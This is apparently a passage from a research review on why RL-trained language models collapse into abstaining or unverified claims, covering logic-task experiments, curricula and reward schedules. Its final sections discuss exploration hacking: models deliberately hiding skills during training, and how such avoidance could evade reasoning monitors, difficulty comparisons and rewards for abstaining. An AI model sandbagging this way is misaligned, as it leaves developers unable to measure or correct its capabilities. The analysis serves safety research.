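Bottman and Oblomkov studied the competition between improvement and abstention more closely with a logic task in which the certain payoff goes to an unproved claim instead of "I don't know". Each problem gives some facts, some rules and a goal. For example, the facts might be A and B, and the rules might be that A and B together give C, C gives D, and F gives E. The goal D then follows, but it wouldn't if the second rule were "F gives D", because nothing gives F.

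The model must either call the goal derivable and prove it, or call it underivable and list everything that does follow. On problems whose goal doesn't follow, the rewards correspond to those in abstention training:

| Response | Reward | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| "Derivable", which can't have a valid proof | 0.6 | "I don't know" |
| "Underivable", with a correct list | r | Correct answer |
| "Underivable", with an incorrect list | 0 | Wrong answer |

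The researchers deliberately rewarded the false claim to imitate training where one of the two verdicts can't be verified, such as when a model is rewarded for calling a program correct if the available tests find no bug. The rewards match those for abstention, but here the false claim earns the guaranteed reward and the honest response is risky.

The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on worked examples. Its lists were correct 77% of the time on problems built from two-level proofs and 66% on those built from three-level proofs.

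### Paying at random

The researchers compared this reward with a control that ignored the list. For the verdict "underivable" on an underivable problem, the control gave a reward of r with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate. At the start, an attempt therefore had the same average reward as under the real checker, but improving the lists did not increase the reward.

The table shows the share of underivable problems that each trained model correctly called underivable. Each percentage comes from one run, except in the last cell.

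| Proof levels | Starting ratio | Real checker | Random pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.80 | 0%, 0% | 0% |
| Two | 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| Two | 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| Two | 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| Two | 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 0.92 | 20%, 47%, 36% | 0–0.2% in three runs |

At a starting ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the real checker fell to lows of 6–48% and then recovered to 68–85%. Their success rate on fresh problems rose from 77% to 86–87%, which raised the ratio to about 1.06. All four runs with random rewards collapsed. If the kind of reward made no difference, this split of the eight runs would occur by chance one time in 70. The recoveries weren't steady. One run was at 72% after 80 steps, 42% after 140 and 83% after 160, so its final figure depends a lot on when training stopped.

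To improve, the models needed a reward that distinguished good attempts from bad ones. At ratios of 1.07 and 3.0, they kept attempting the problems with both random rewards and rewards from the real checker, but their lists stayed 77% correct with random rewards and reached 86–87% with the real checker.

The real checker could also have helped without the model improving, because it rewards attempts more often on problems the model usually solves. A model could keep attempting those problems and bluff on the others. Bottman and Oblomkov checked for this in the runs at 0.95. By the end, 89.8% of attempts were correct. The starting model had been correct 78.4% of the time on the same problems and 77.3% on all problems. Choosing easier problems therefore accounts for about 1 point of the 12-point gain, and improvement accounts for the other 11.

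They ran no random-reward control on the mathematics problems, where the result would have been harder to interpret. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that random rewards did little for a Llama model or even harmed it, and suggests that the Qwen model may have seen the test problems before. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers another explanation, that random updates can reinforce useful behavior that the prompt already brings out. Either effect could have raised accuracy in the control. The logic task avoided this problem because random rewards did not change the success rate.

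### How much improvement can rescue

Improvement can prevent collapse only if a run starts slightly below the threshold. In the two-level logic task, the success rate rose from 77% to about 87% at most. Even if the model never stopped attempting problems, that gain could bring the ratio to 1 only if it started at about 0.89 or higher. The two runs that started at 0.80 would have needed a 97% success rate, and both collapsed.

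The improvement also has to come before the attempts stop. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simple model of this, in which each step closes a fraction of the remaining skill gap proportional to the share of responses that are attempts. With their fitted constant, 40 steps close about 36% of the gap if every response is an attempt, but only about 5% if one in eight is.

They fitted the race model without using the two-level runs at 0.80, 0.93 and 0.95. For the real checker, it predicted a 0% chance of survival at 0.80, where neither of the two runs survived. At 0.93 it predicted 15–59%, and one of two survived. At 0.95 it predicted about 100%, and all four survived. Before the three-level runs at 0.92, they recorded a prediction that each checked run would have a 4–13% chance of surviving, and none of the three did. That alone is weak evidence, because the simple rule with a fixed success rate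 also predicts no survivors. The race model also predicted that the checked runs would stay above the random-pay runs, which they did from step 60 onward.

Chance strongly affects the outcome near the threshold. The two checked runs at 0.93 differed only in the order of their training data and looked alike for 30 steps, but one finished at 76% and the other at 35%. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) reports similar behavior in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained to agree with its own other answers. At one setting near the tipping point, six of seven runs collapsed, with only the seed and learning rate varying. The mathematics run that survived at 1.25 times the critical penalty had a ratio of 0.94. It was the only run at that setting, so it shows that a model can escape collapse there but not how often.

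The same kind of race could explain why the logic-puzzle model at λ = 10 recovered on easy puzzles. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest testing this with random rewards.

All of these models started with success rates between 66% and 77%, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about problems that a model rarely solves. With a 10% success rate and λ = 1, the ratio is 0.2, and the success rate would have to increase fivefold before attempting the problem earned as much reward as declining. In the two-level logic task, runs that started at 0.40 and 0.60 had no honest verdicts left by step 40. Unless skills carry over quickly from easier problems or the developer changes the reward during training, a model is least likely to improve in time on the problems where it has the most to learn.

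### When the certain response is sometimes right

In half of the logic problems, the goal did follow, so "derivable" was the right verdict. Updates on those problems also made the model more likely to say "derivable" on other problems. Early in training, this effect can outweigh the incentive to attempt underivable problems, even at a ratio above 1. The two-level runs at 1.07 and 1.25 dropped from 99% honest verdicts to 84–94% at their first evaluations, then recovered as the model settled on the right verdict for the derivable problems and the effect faded.

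The effect was much larger when two models judged whether Python functions were correct. Answering "correct" earned a guaranteed reward, while answering "buggy" was rewarded only if the model gave an input on which the function failed. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the models detected fell from about 65% to 0% for one model and 7% for the other. One had recovered to 39% after 100 steps, and the other to 49% after 200.

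Leaving correct programs out of training removed the dip in one run, but within 30 steps that model was calling every correct program buggy. Rewarding bug-finding too heavily caused a milder version of the same problem. At a reward ratio of 3, the models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they still recognized 79% and 78%.

The mathematics experiment had no problems on which "I don't know" was the right response. A developer who mixes in unanswerable questions might see abstention spread at first, even if answering the solvable problems earns more reward on average than abstaining. Raising the reward for correct answers would counter this, but the code results suggest that too large a reward would teach the model to answer the unanswerable questions as well.

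### What a collapsed model still represents

Bottman and Oblomkov also tested whether the collapsed logic models had lost the distinction between derivable and underivable goals. They fitted a linear probe to the starting model's internal activations, taken just after it read a problem. The probe distinguished the two kinds of problem with 99% accuracy. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models trained on two-level problems.

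Given one derivable and one underivable problem, the probe still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. But with its original cutoff, it classified 55–98% of the underivable problems as derivable, the same mistake the models now made in their answers. The collapse had shifted the scores of the underivable problems toward "derivable", but the two groups' scores remained largely separate.

So the models still represented a distinction they no longer reported. This fits the factual-question experiments of Che and colleagues, whose collapsed models still answered easy questions correctly when forced to. The probe result is weaker evidence of ability, because recognizing that a goal doesn't follow is easier than listing everything that does, and a probe can detect information the model no longer uses. The researchers also didn't probe the mathematics models that abstained to check whether the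 activations still predict which problems the models can solve.

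## Curricula that build skill before abstention pays

A model can learn to abstain before it learns to solve hard problems because its early attempts succeed too rarely to earn more reward than abstaining. A curriculum reorders training so that the model faces this tradeoff later, when it is stronger. Developers can vary the difficulty of the problems, the size of the rewards, or both over the course of training.

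Generous rewards for answering keep the model attempting hard problems, but that isn't enough for it to learn if its attempts almost never succeed. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. The model then needs easier problems that teach skills it can use on the hard ones.

### Short conversations before long ones

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) ordered training by difficulty in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*. They studied conversations in which a user reveals a problem piece by piece. Models often answer before they have all the pieces, then build on their wrong guesses.

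Their method, RLAAR, uses two kinds of conversation. In solvable ones, the user eventually supplies every piece, and a correct final answer earns 1. In unsolvable ones, which make up 10% of the main training, some pieces never arrive, and ending with "Abstain" earns 1. Everything else earns 0. Training has three stages:

1. The model solves complete problems given in a single message, with no reward for abstaining. Its average reward becomes the baseline.
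2. Conversations start with two pieces. Whenever the recent average reward reaches 80% of the baseline, training adds another piece, up to five.
3. The number of pieces varies at random between one and five, for at most 100 more steps.

The training data were 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 programming problems. In the table, "accuracy kept" is the ratio of accuracy when the problem arrives in pieces to accuracy when it arrives all at once, averaged over four kinds of task.

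| Model | Accuracy kept | Abstention on unsolvable conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8% → 71.9% | 23.0% → 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 75.1% | 33.5% → 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54.6% → 76.4% | 30.5% → 67.6% |

Little of the rise in this ratio came from the model getting worse at complete problems. In mathematics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on problems given in pieces rose from 72.8% to 82.2%, while its accuracy on complete problems fell only from 88.4% to 87.2%. Its accuracy on database tasks given in pieces also rose, from 46.1% to 63.2%, although the training data included no database tasks.

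Li and colleagues then varied the gate between levels, using Qwen3-1.7B. The run without a curriculum went straight to the third stage.

| Gate, as a share of the baseline | Accuracy kept | Abstention on unsolvable conversations | Steps before the third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 63.2% | 57.8% | 0 |
| 60% | 40.9% | 47.6% | 40 |
| 70% | 62.1% | 60.7% | 70 |
| 80% | 71.9% | 68.4% | 90 |
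| 90% | 72.2% | 66.4% | 470 |
| 100% | 65.6% | 64.3% | more than 1,000 |

The default curriculum beat no curriculum by 8.7 points in accuracy kept and 10.6 in abstention. Longer training could explain some of this gain, since the default run had up to 190 steps and the run without a curriculum had at most 100. It can't explain all of it, because the 70% run also trained longer and gained almost nothing.

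Li and colleagues suggest that a low gate lets the model advance before it has learned much. But the run without a curriculum had no gate, and it did far better than the 60% run, which finished below the untrained model's 58.8%. With one result per setting, it's hard to tell how much of this is due to chance. The comparison also can't separate the effect of short conversations from the effect of a first stage without abstention, because removing the curriculum removed both.

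### A curriculum does not fix the payoffs

Another set of runs kept the default curriculum and varied the share of unsolvable conversations. If the success rate on solvable conversations is above the value in the last column, always answering earns more reward than always abstaining.

| Unsolvable share | Accuracy kept | Abstention on unsolvable conversations | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
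| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% | 11% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% | 25% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% | 43% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% | 67% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% | 100% |

As the share of unsolvable problems grew, the model drifted toward abstaining on every problem, even though it had practiced on easy ones first. Li and colleagues attribute this to abstaining being much easier to learn than solving.

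The gate may have made this worse, because it counts rewards for abstaining as well as for solving. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved about half of the complete mathematics and programming problems in the tests. If its baseline in training was similar, the gate's threshold was about 40%. If half of the conversations were unsolvable, a model that always abstained would score 50% and pass every level without solving anything. If only 10% were unsolvable, it would score 10% and not advance. A gate based only on solvable conversations would avoid this.

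### Generous payoffs, then a cut

Bottman and Oblomkov kept the problems the same and changed the payoffs. The idea resembles older methods, such as training image classifiers without their abstain option at first, but their threshold also tells a developer when to change the reward:

1. Train with a real checker at payoffs where an attempt earns more, on average, than the certain response.
2. Measure the trained model's success rate. Once attempts would still earn more under the harsher payoffs, switch to those.

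They tested this on their logic task, where the certain response is to answer "derivable" without proof. Honesty here is the share of underivable problems that the model calls "underivable", the verdict that needs proof.

For three-level problems, the generous phase lasted 200 steps, during which only valid proofs and lists received any reward. This raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. The researchers then set the reward for a correct list to 0.83. At that setting, the original model's expected reward for an attempt was 0.92 times the certain reward, and the improved model's was 1.07 times the certain reward.

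| Proof levels and training | Ratio for the original model | Ratio at the start of the harsher phase | Lowest honesty | Final honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three, harsh from the start (3 runs) | 0.92 | 0.92 | 4–15% | 20–47% |
| Three, generous first (3 runs) | 0.92 | 1.07 | 67–80% | 78–82% |
| Two, harsh from the start (4 runs) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 6–48% | 68–85% |
| Two, generous first (1 run) | 0.95 | 1.06 | 89% | 99% |
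| Two, generous first with random pay (1 run) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 29% | 83% |

The three-level result is the strongest evidence for the schedule, since even the worst scheduled run stayed well above the best final result without it. However, all three scheduled runs started from the same improved model, and they had 360 steps of training in total, while the unscheduled runs had 160. Two of the three unscheduled runs were at their highest point since their early drop when training stopped. Running them for another 200 steps would show how much of the gap comes from the order of the payoffs.

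A generous phase could help even if the model's lists didn't improve, because it gives the model time to settle on the right verdict for derivable problems, which otherwise pull it toward "derivable" early in training. The run in the last row, which was rewarded at random, tests this. Its success rate stayed at 76%, and its honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering. Honesty in the run with the real checker never fell below 89%, so the improvement in skill seems to matter, although this compares only one run of each kind.

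The schedule offers less protection if the ratio is cut too far. When the researchers reduced the improved three-level model's ratio to 0.93, its honesty fell to 18% and had recovered only to 38% after 100 steps. The original model collapsed completely under the same payoffs. An improved two-level model trained at a ratio of 0.60 had stopped giving honest verdicts by step 60.

Bottman and Oblomkov did not test the schedule with "I don't know" as the certain response. Under a ternary reward, it would mean starting with a small penalty for errors and raising it as the model improves. Their critical-penalty formula, p/(1 − p), gives the highest penalty at each success rate:

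| Current success rate | Highest penalty at which answering still pays |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |

At a 10% success rate, the reward in the generous phase is close to the ordinary binary reward. The table applies to training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### Letting the payoffs follow the success rate

Arora and colleagues tested a continuous version of this schedule, in which the reward for abstaining was a fixed multiple of the model's current success rate. On mathematics problems, this could make the model stop abstaining. That is expected if the multiple is below 1, because attempting a problem then always earns more on average than abstaining. The reward therefore pushes a model that can't yet tell hard problems from easy ones to attempt everything, no matter how much it improves.

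Their own method, GracefulRL, needs no schedule. For each problem, let S be the probability of success and E the probability of an error. Training maximizes

(1 − c) × log S + c × log(1 − E)

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how cautious the model should be. Because of the logarithm, raising S from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 40% to 80%, so rare successes get a large weight.

We can work out where this leads on a single problem if a fraction q of attempts succeed and q doesn't change. If the model attempts the problem in a share a of its responses, then S = aq and E = a(1 − q). The objective is highest at

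a = (1 − c)/(1 − q)

or at a = 1 if q is at least c. With c = 0.4 and a 10% success rate, the model attempts the problem 67% of the time. An ordinary reward of 0.4 for abstaining would favor never attempting it. GracefulRL therefore preserves practice on hard problems, at the cost of more errors than that reward would justify. The protection weakens when successes are so rare that a group contains none, since the sample then provides nothing for the first term to reinforce.

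With c = 0.4, ordinary policy-gradient training made Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, the same model ended up answering 21% correctly and abstaining on 58%. Arora and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to adjust its caution to the prompt. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it answered 79.1% incorrectly when told to always answer. When told to be careful, it answered 8.9% incorrectly, and its success rate was only 3.1 points lower.

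### Hard examples that do have answers

A training set can also teach a model that difficulty itself is a reason to abstain, if most of the hard-looking examples have no answer. Park, Cho and Lee (2026) tried to prevent this in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* by adding hard examples that the model can answer.

A single model was trained as both a searcher, which collects documents, and a generator, which answers from them. The generator earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer if the documents contain enough evidence, and for abstaining if they don't. Suppose only the sets with few irrelevant passages contain enough evidence. A generator that abstains whenever there are many irrelevant passages then does well in training, but it never learns to find an answer among them.

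Park and colleagues prove a version of this for a generator that answers whenever the difficulty of its evidence is below some threshold. If sufficient evidence is always easy, raising the threshold past that level only makes the generator answer more cases with insufficient evidence, where abstaining would have earned more. Adding enough harder cases that the generator can sometimes answer raises the best threshold. To create such cases, they mix irrelevant or weakly related documents with ones that contain the answer.

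Without these examples, Qwen3-8B answered much less often during training when the evidence was sufficient. Its average accuracy on seven sets of questions was 44.6% instead of 47.2%, with losses ranging from 0.8 points on Bamboogle to 5.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The researchers had turned off abstention for these tests, so accuracy was lower because the model gave more wrong answers, not because it declined more questions.

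Part of the 2.6 points may be unrelated to abstention, since practice with irrelevant documents should help any model that reads search results. Training a model with the same added documents but no option to abstain would help separate the two effects. The examples are also hard in only one way, because the answer is still somewhere in the documents. A math problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts is hard in a different way, and adding more such problems under a fixed penalty would produce more failed attempts, which training would discourage.

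### Keeping some abstentions

After a long phase without abstention, later training may have no abstentions to reinforce. This happened to KARL when its whole first stage used the binary reward. Zhang and colleagues' cold start also removed abstentions, but fixed rewards later brought them back. A batch of 512 responses has about a 40% chance of containing an abstention if the model abstains once in 1,000 responses, but only about 0.5% if it abstains once in 100,000.

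This risk is not visible in the logic task, because "derivable" was the right verdict for half of the problems and the model kept using it throughout the generous phase. If every training problem is solvable, "I don't know" is never the right answer, so the model may stop using it. Including a few unanswerable problems can prevent this, as the 10% share did in the runs by Li and colleagues.

Park and colleagues tried the opposite order, ending training with about 100 steps that rewarded only correct answers. This raised average accuracy with abstention turned off by another 0.7 points. A developer who wants the deployed model to abstain would need to check that it still does after such a stage.

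### Reaching the hard problems

A strict gate can keep a model on easy problems for most of its training. When Li and colleagues required the full baseline reward at each level, the model repeatedly got stuck and, by their account, advanced only by overfitting the training data. If the best achievable success rate on harder problems is below the gate, the model never advances. A time limit on each level would prevent this, but the model would then reach the hard problems with a low success rate, and a fixed reward for abstaining could still teach it to abstain rather than solve them.

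Payoff schedules have a similar problem because they use average accuracy to decide when to raise the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 59% of the time. Its average of 77% is high enough for a penalty of 3, which has a break-even accuracy of 75%. At that penalty, answering still earns more than abstaining on average, but updates on the harder half favor abstaining. If the model can tell the two halves apart, it will stop attempting the harder problems. A developer who thinks those problems are still learnable could keep the smaller penalty for them until their own success rate is high enough. The developer could measure that rate by sampling attempts with abstention forbidden.

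## Abstention collapse and exploration hacking compared

A model that keeps declining problems it can solve may simply be following its reward. In principle, it could also be declining on purpose, to control how training changes it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) define exploration hacking as a model strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the result. For example, a model might hide a dangerous skill so that developers who use training to look for it conclude that the model lacks it.

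The researchers found that models deliberately built to stop reinforcement learning from bringing out their abilities could do so. *Exploration hacking*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that the frontier models examined could reason about doing this when given an incentive, but showed no spontaneous tendency to do it.

The 2022 essay *Gradient hacking*, on how models might steer their own training, described a policy that can identify which actions would earn more reward but never takes them, so training never reinforces them. The essay first called this "RL credit hacking", and a later edit changed the term to "exploration hacking". By 2023, that name was in use in discussions of whether developers can trust tests that use reinforcement learning to reveal what a model can do.

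### What the two failures share

In both failures, the successes that training would need to reinforce almost never appear, either because earlier training made attempts rare or because the model is holding back. The cause does not affect the update, since in nearly all groups on those problems every response gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

The two failures are so alike in this respect that they are hard to separate with a formal definition. Jang and colleagues give two conditions for exploration hacking. On some part of the training data, the model almost never produces the responses the developer hopes to reinforce, yet it is able to produce them. They suggest that a model may have this ability if it produces such responses when the prompt is slightly different, or if another model with nearly the same weights produces them.

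A collapsed model can meet both conditions. In the factual-question experiments of Che and colleagues, the small model stopped answering easy questions that it still got right when forced to answer. Its starting version, only ten updates away, answered nearly all of them. Only the word "strategically" rules this case out, and it appears in the verbal definition but not in the formal one.

### The difference in cause

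Abstention collapse does not require a model to know anything about its training. Che and colleagues produced it in simulations with four adjustable parameters, which are too few to represent a plan. According to Jang and colleagues, exploration hacking requires five things, each building on the ones before. The model must recognize that it is in training, tend to reason strategically, be able to find an effective strategy, act on it consistently, and continue to do so under pressure from the reward.

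That pressure is the main practical difference. When only correct answers earn a reward, training reinforces accidental successes, so a model that is hiding a skill has to avoid succeeding almost every time. A collapsing model is going where the reward pushes it. (Exploration hacking doesn't always sacrifice reward. Jang and colleagues also include models that earn high reward while steering training toward behavior they prefer.)

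Unwanted behavior can also survive training when the model has no plan to keep it and the reward does not favor it. In a 2026 article, Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe five steps by which training corrects such behavior. Training has to present situations that bring the behavior out, the model has to act differently in some of them, acting differently has to change the reward, the reward has to change the model, and that change has to carry over to other situations. An ordinary flaw at any step can let the behavior persist.

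Their own experiments, on debates between models, are a warning that underperformance can look like successful exploration hacking when it has another cause. The models still underperformed on one group of questions after training, even though they often revealed what they were doing and training penalized them for it. The underperformance lasted because improvement on the other questions had stopped carrying over to that group. Abstention collapse has nearly the opposite problem, since what the model learns on hard questions carries over too well to easy ones.

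The KL penalty also affects the two failures differently. In abstention collapse, the reference model usually answers, so the penalty pulls toward answering, but too weakly to help. Brown and colleagues point out that in exploration hacking, if the reference model already avoided some problems before training, a stronger penalty helps preserve that avoidance.

They consider exploration hacking a slightly fuzzy concept and use a broader definition, under which the model needn't know anything about its training. Abstention collapse would nearly count under that definition. The narrower definition seems more useful for choosing a remedy, because a developer can prevent a collapse by changing the reward, whereas a model that plans to avoid success might respond to the new reward by finding another way to do so.

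### Tests that could separate them

Four tests give different results, at least in simple cases:

| Test | If the reward is the cause | If the model has a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without paying for abstention | Correct answers return | Correct answers stay rare |
| Force the model to answer | Accuracy stays near its starting level | Accuracy may be low |
| Compare equally difficult subjects | Similar abstention rates | More abstention on particular subjects |
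| Read the stated reasoning | Mentions doubt, effort or points | Mentions the effects of training |

Retraining is probably the most informative of these. If abstention disappears and correct answers return once the developer stops rewarding abstention, that reward was very likely the cause. Across seven combinations of model and task, none of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs collapsed when the average reward for an attempt was initially higher than the reward for the response with a guaranteed reward.

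However, the developer should retrain from the starting model, because changing the rewards for a model that has already collapsed may do nothing. Such a model makes too few attempts for the new reward to reinforce. Bottman and Oblomkov's deepest collapses left at most 3% honest verdicts and looked permanent. A developer who expected a quick recovery could mistake the lack of one for deliberate resistance. Reducing the reward for declining without removing it may not help either, since GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the effect of its size in groups without a correct answer.

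The test can also mislead in the other direction. A model that is exploration hacking might stop declining and give wrong answers instead. Its abstention rate would then fall just as it would after an ordinary collapse, so the developer also has to check how often the model answers correctly. If correct answers stay rare, the model may be avoiding success, or it may never have been able to solve the problems.

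Forcing answers helps with that last question but reveals little about motive. High accuracy proves that the model has the ability, but both failures involve an ability the model isn't using. Low accuracy is ambiguous, because a model that declines on purpose could also answer wrongly on purpose. Training briefly on correct examples may resolve the ambiguity. Jang and colleagues found that it quickly restored the abilities their models had suppressed, whereas a model that lacked the skill would presumably need longer. But a quick recovery wouldn't reveal why the model hadn't been using the skill. Probing the model's activations has the same limitation, since a collapsed model can still represent a distinction it no longer reports, and so could a model that was hiding it.

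Comparing abstention rates across subjects may be a better test of motive, but the comparison has to account for difficulty. A reward that is the same for every abstention gives a model no incentive to decline one subject more often than another of equal difficulty. When difficulty differs, ordinary training can produce patterns that look selective. The Llama model that Gao and colleagues trained with the ternary reward declined more than half of the biomedical questions but very few grade-school mathematics problems. A developer worried about hidden biological knowledge might find that suspicious, but a simpler explanation is that the model was already much better at the mathematics before training.

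Matching subjects by difficulty doesn't fully distinguish abstention collapse from exploration hacking. Zhang and colleagues' search agents declined more questions from the easier of two collections, perhaps because failed searches were easier to recognize there. Safety training also teaches many models to decline questions on dangerous subjects. And if the developer measures difficulty by the model's own success rate, a model that fails on purpose makes the subject look hard, which hides the avoidance. Success rates from other models of similar ability would be a safer measure.

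The fourth test, reading the model's reasoning, can provide direct evidence of a plan. Monitors that read the reasoning detected the models built by Jang and colleagues, but those models relied on explicit reasoning about what they were doing. An earlier article by the same team, *A conceptual framework for exploration hacking*, lists as an open problem the case where a model avoids exploring without writing about it. A lack of suspicious reasoning is therefore weak evidence that there is no plan.

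Some of the models that collapsed also had no reasoning to read. Che and colleagues' models used their first token to choose between answering and declining, and the KARL models had to answer immediately. The logic-puzzle models of Mohamadi and colleagues did give reasons, but the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones.

### How a reward for abstaining could protect a plan

A reward for abstaining could make exploration hacking easier to sustain. This argument is based on the arithmetic of the rewards, not on experimental results.

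Consider a model that deliberately declines a problem in seven out of eight responses, but attempts it in the eighth. The table gives the average advantage of that attempt, without division by the standard deviation:

| Success rate of the attempt | Reward for correct answers only | Ternary reward, λ = 1 | Ternary reward, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.09 | −0.70 | −7.79 |
| 30% | +0.26 | −0.35 | −5.86 |
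| 60% | +0.53 | +0.18 | −2.98 |
| 90% | +0.79 | +0.70 | −0.09 |

When only correct answers earn a reward, attempts get a positive advantage on average at every success rate, so training works against the plan to avoid them. With the ternary reward at λ = 1, training still works against the plan on problems that the model solves more than half of the time, but reinforces avoidance on problems it solves less often. At λ = 10, training reinforces avoidance even on problems with a 90% success rate.

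The model would no longer need the consistency that exploration hacking usually requires, because its occasional attempts would tend to strengthen the habit of declining. Brown and colleagues note that, in general, training is very unlikely to correct a behavior if departing from it doesn't raise the reward. Declining on purpose would also look like following instructions, because several of the prompts in the abstention experiments told the model to say "I don't know" when it was unsure.

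Rewards based on the model's success rate could be easier still to exploit, because they use the model's performance to measure its ability. KARL rewards abstention when no response in the group is correct, so a model that withheld every correct answer would earn the full reward for declining. The labels that Liang and colleagues used would give better protection, since their reward subtracts a point for abstaining on any question marked answerable in the training data, even if the model never answers it.

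A strategic model might also lose control of the result. Training on one problem changes how the model handles others, so rewarding it for declining one subject could lead it to decline others, and eventually to ordinary collapse. The developer would then see a model that declined almost everything, with no pattern by subject to suggest that the model had started the collapse deliberately.

### The case for paying anyway

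Without a reward for abstaining, training pushes the model to guess, as the search agent Search-R1 did on unanswerable questions.

The model may also learn to claim success that nobody can check. Bottman and Oblomkov show that a guaranteed reward can teach either kind of dishonesty. A model that gets this reward for saying "I don't know" learns to claim ignorance falsely, while one that gets it for an unchecked claim that a program is correct learns to overlook bugs. False ignorance is usually less harmful, since the user at least knows to look elsewhere.

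Developers can sometimes avoid this choice by checking every kind of answer. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded their logic models only for valid proofs and complete lists, the models gave the honest verdict on 90–99.5% of underivable problems throughout training. But tests can't prove most programs correct, and a failed search for an answer doesn't prove that none exists.

Abstentions are also easier to count than deliberate mistakes. Suppose a model can solve 80% of the problems in some subject but holds back on a random half of all the problems. If it holds back by giving wrong answers, it gets 40% right and 60% wrong, and looks like a weaker model. If it abstains instead, it gets 40% right and 10% wrong and declines the other 50%. A developer would see that the model gets 80% of its answers right but declines half of the problems, and would have good reason to force it to answer the ones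 it declines.

The ternary reward favors abstentions over deliberate mistakes, which are less visible, because a mistake loses λ points and an abstention loses none. This incentive could reinforce strategic avoidance, but it would also make the avoidance easier to see. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether anyone checks the abstentions.

A separate confidence report might offer the same visibility without rewarding avoidance. In the design of Che and colleagues, the model always answers, and it reports low confidence instead of saying "I don't know". Suppose a model always reports zero confidence and usually gives a deliberately wrong answer. With their correctness reward of 2 points, an occasional real attempt earns 1 point more than a deliberate mistake if it succeeds, and the same if it fails. Training then favors the attempt exactly as much as it does when only correct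 answers earn a reward, and the developer can still count the low-confidence answers. But Che and colleagues designed the report to prevent collapse, and did not test it on a model that was trying to hide what it could do.
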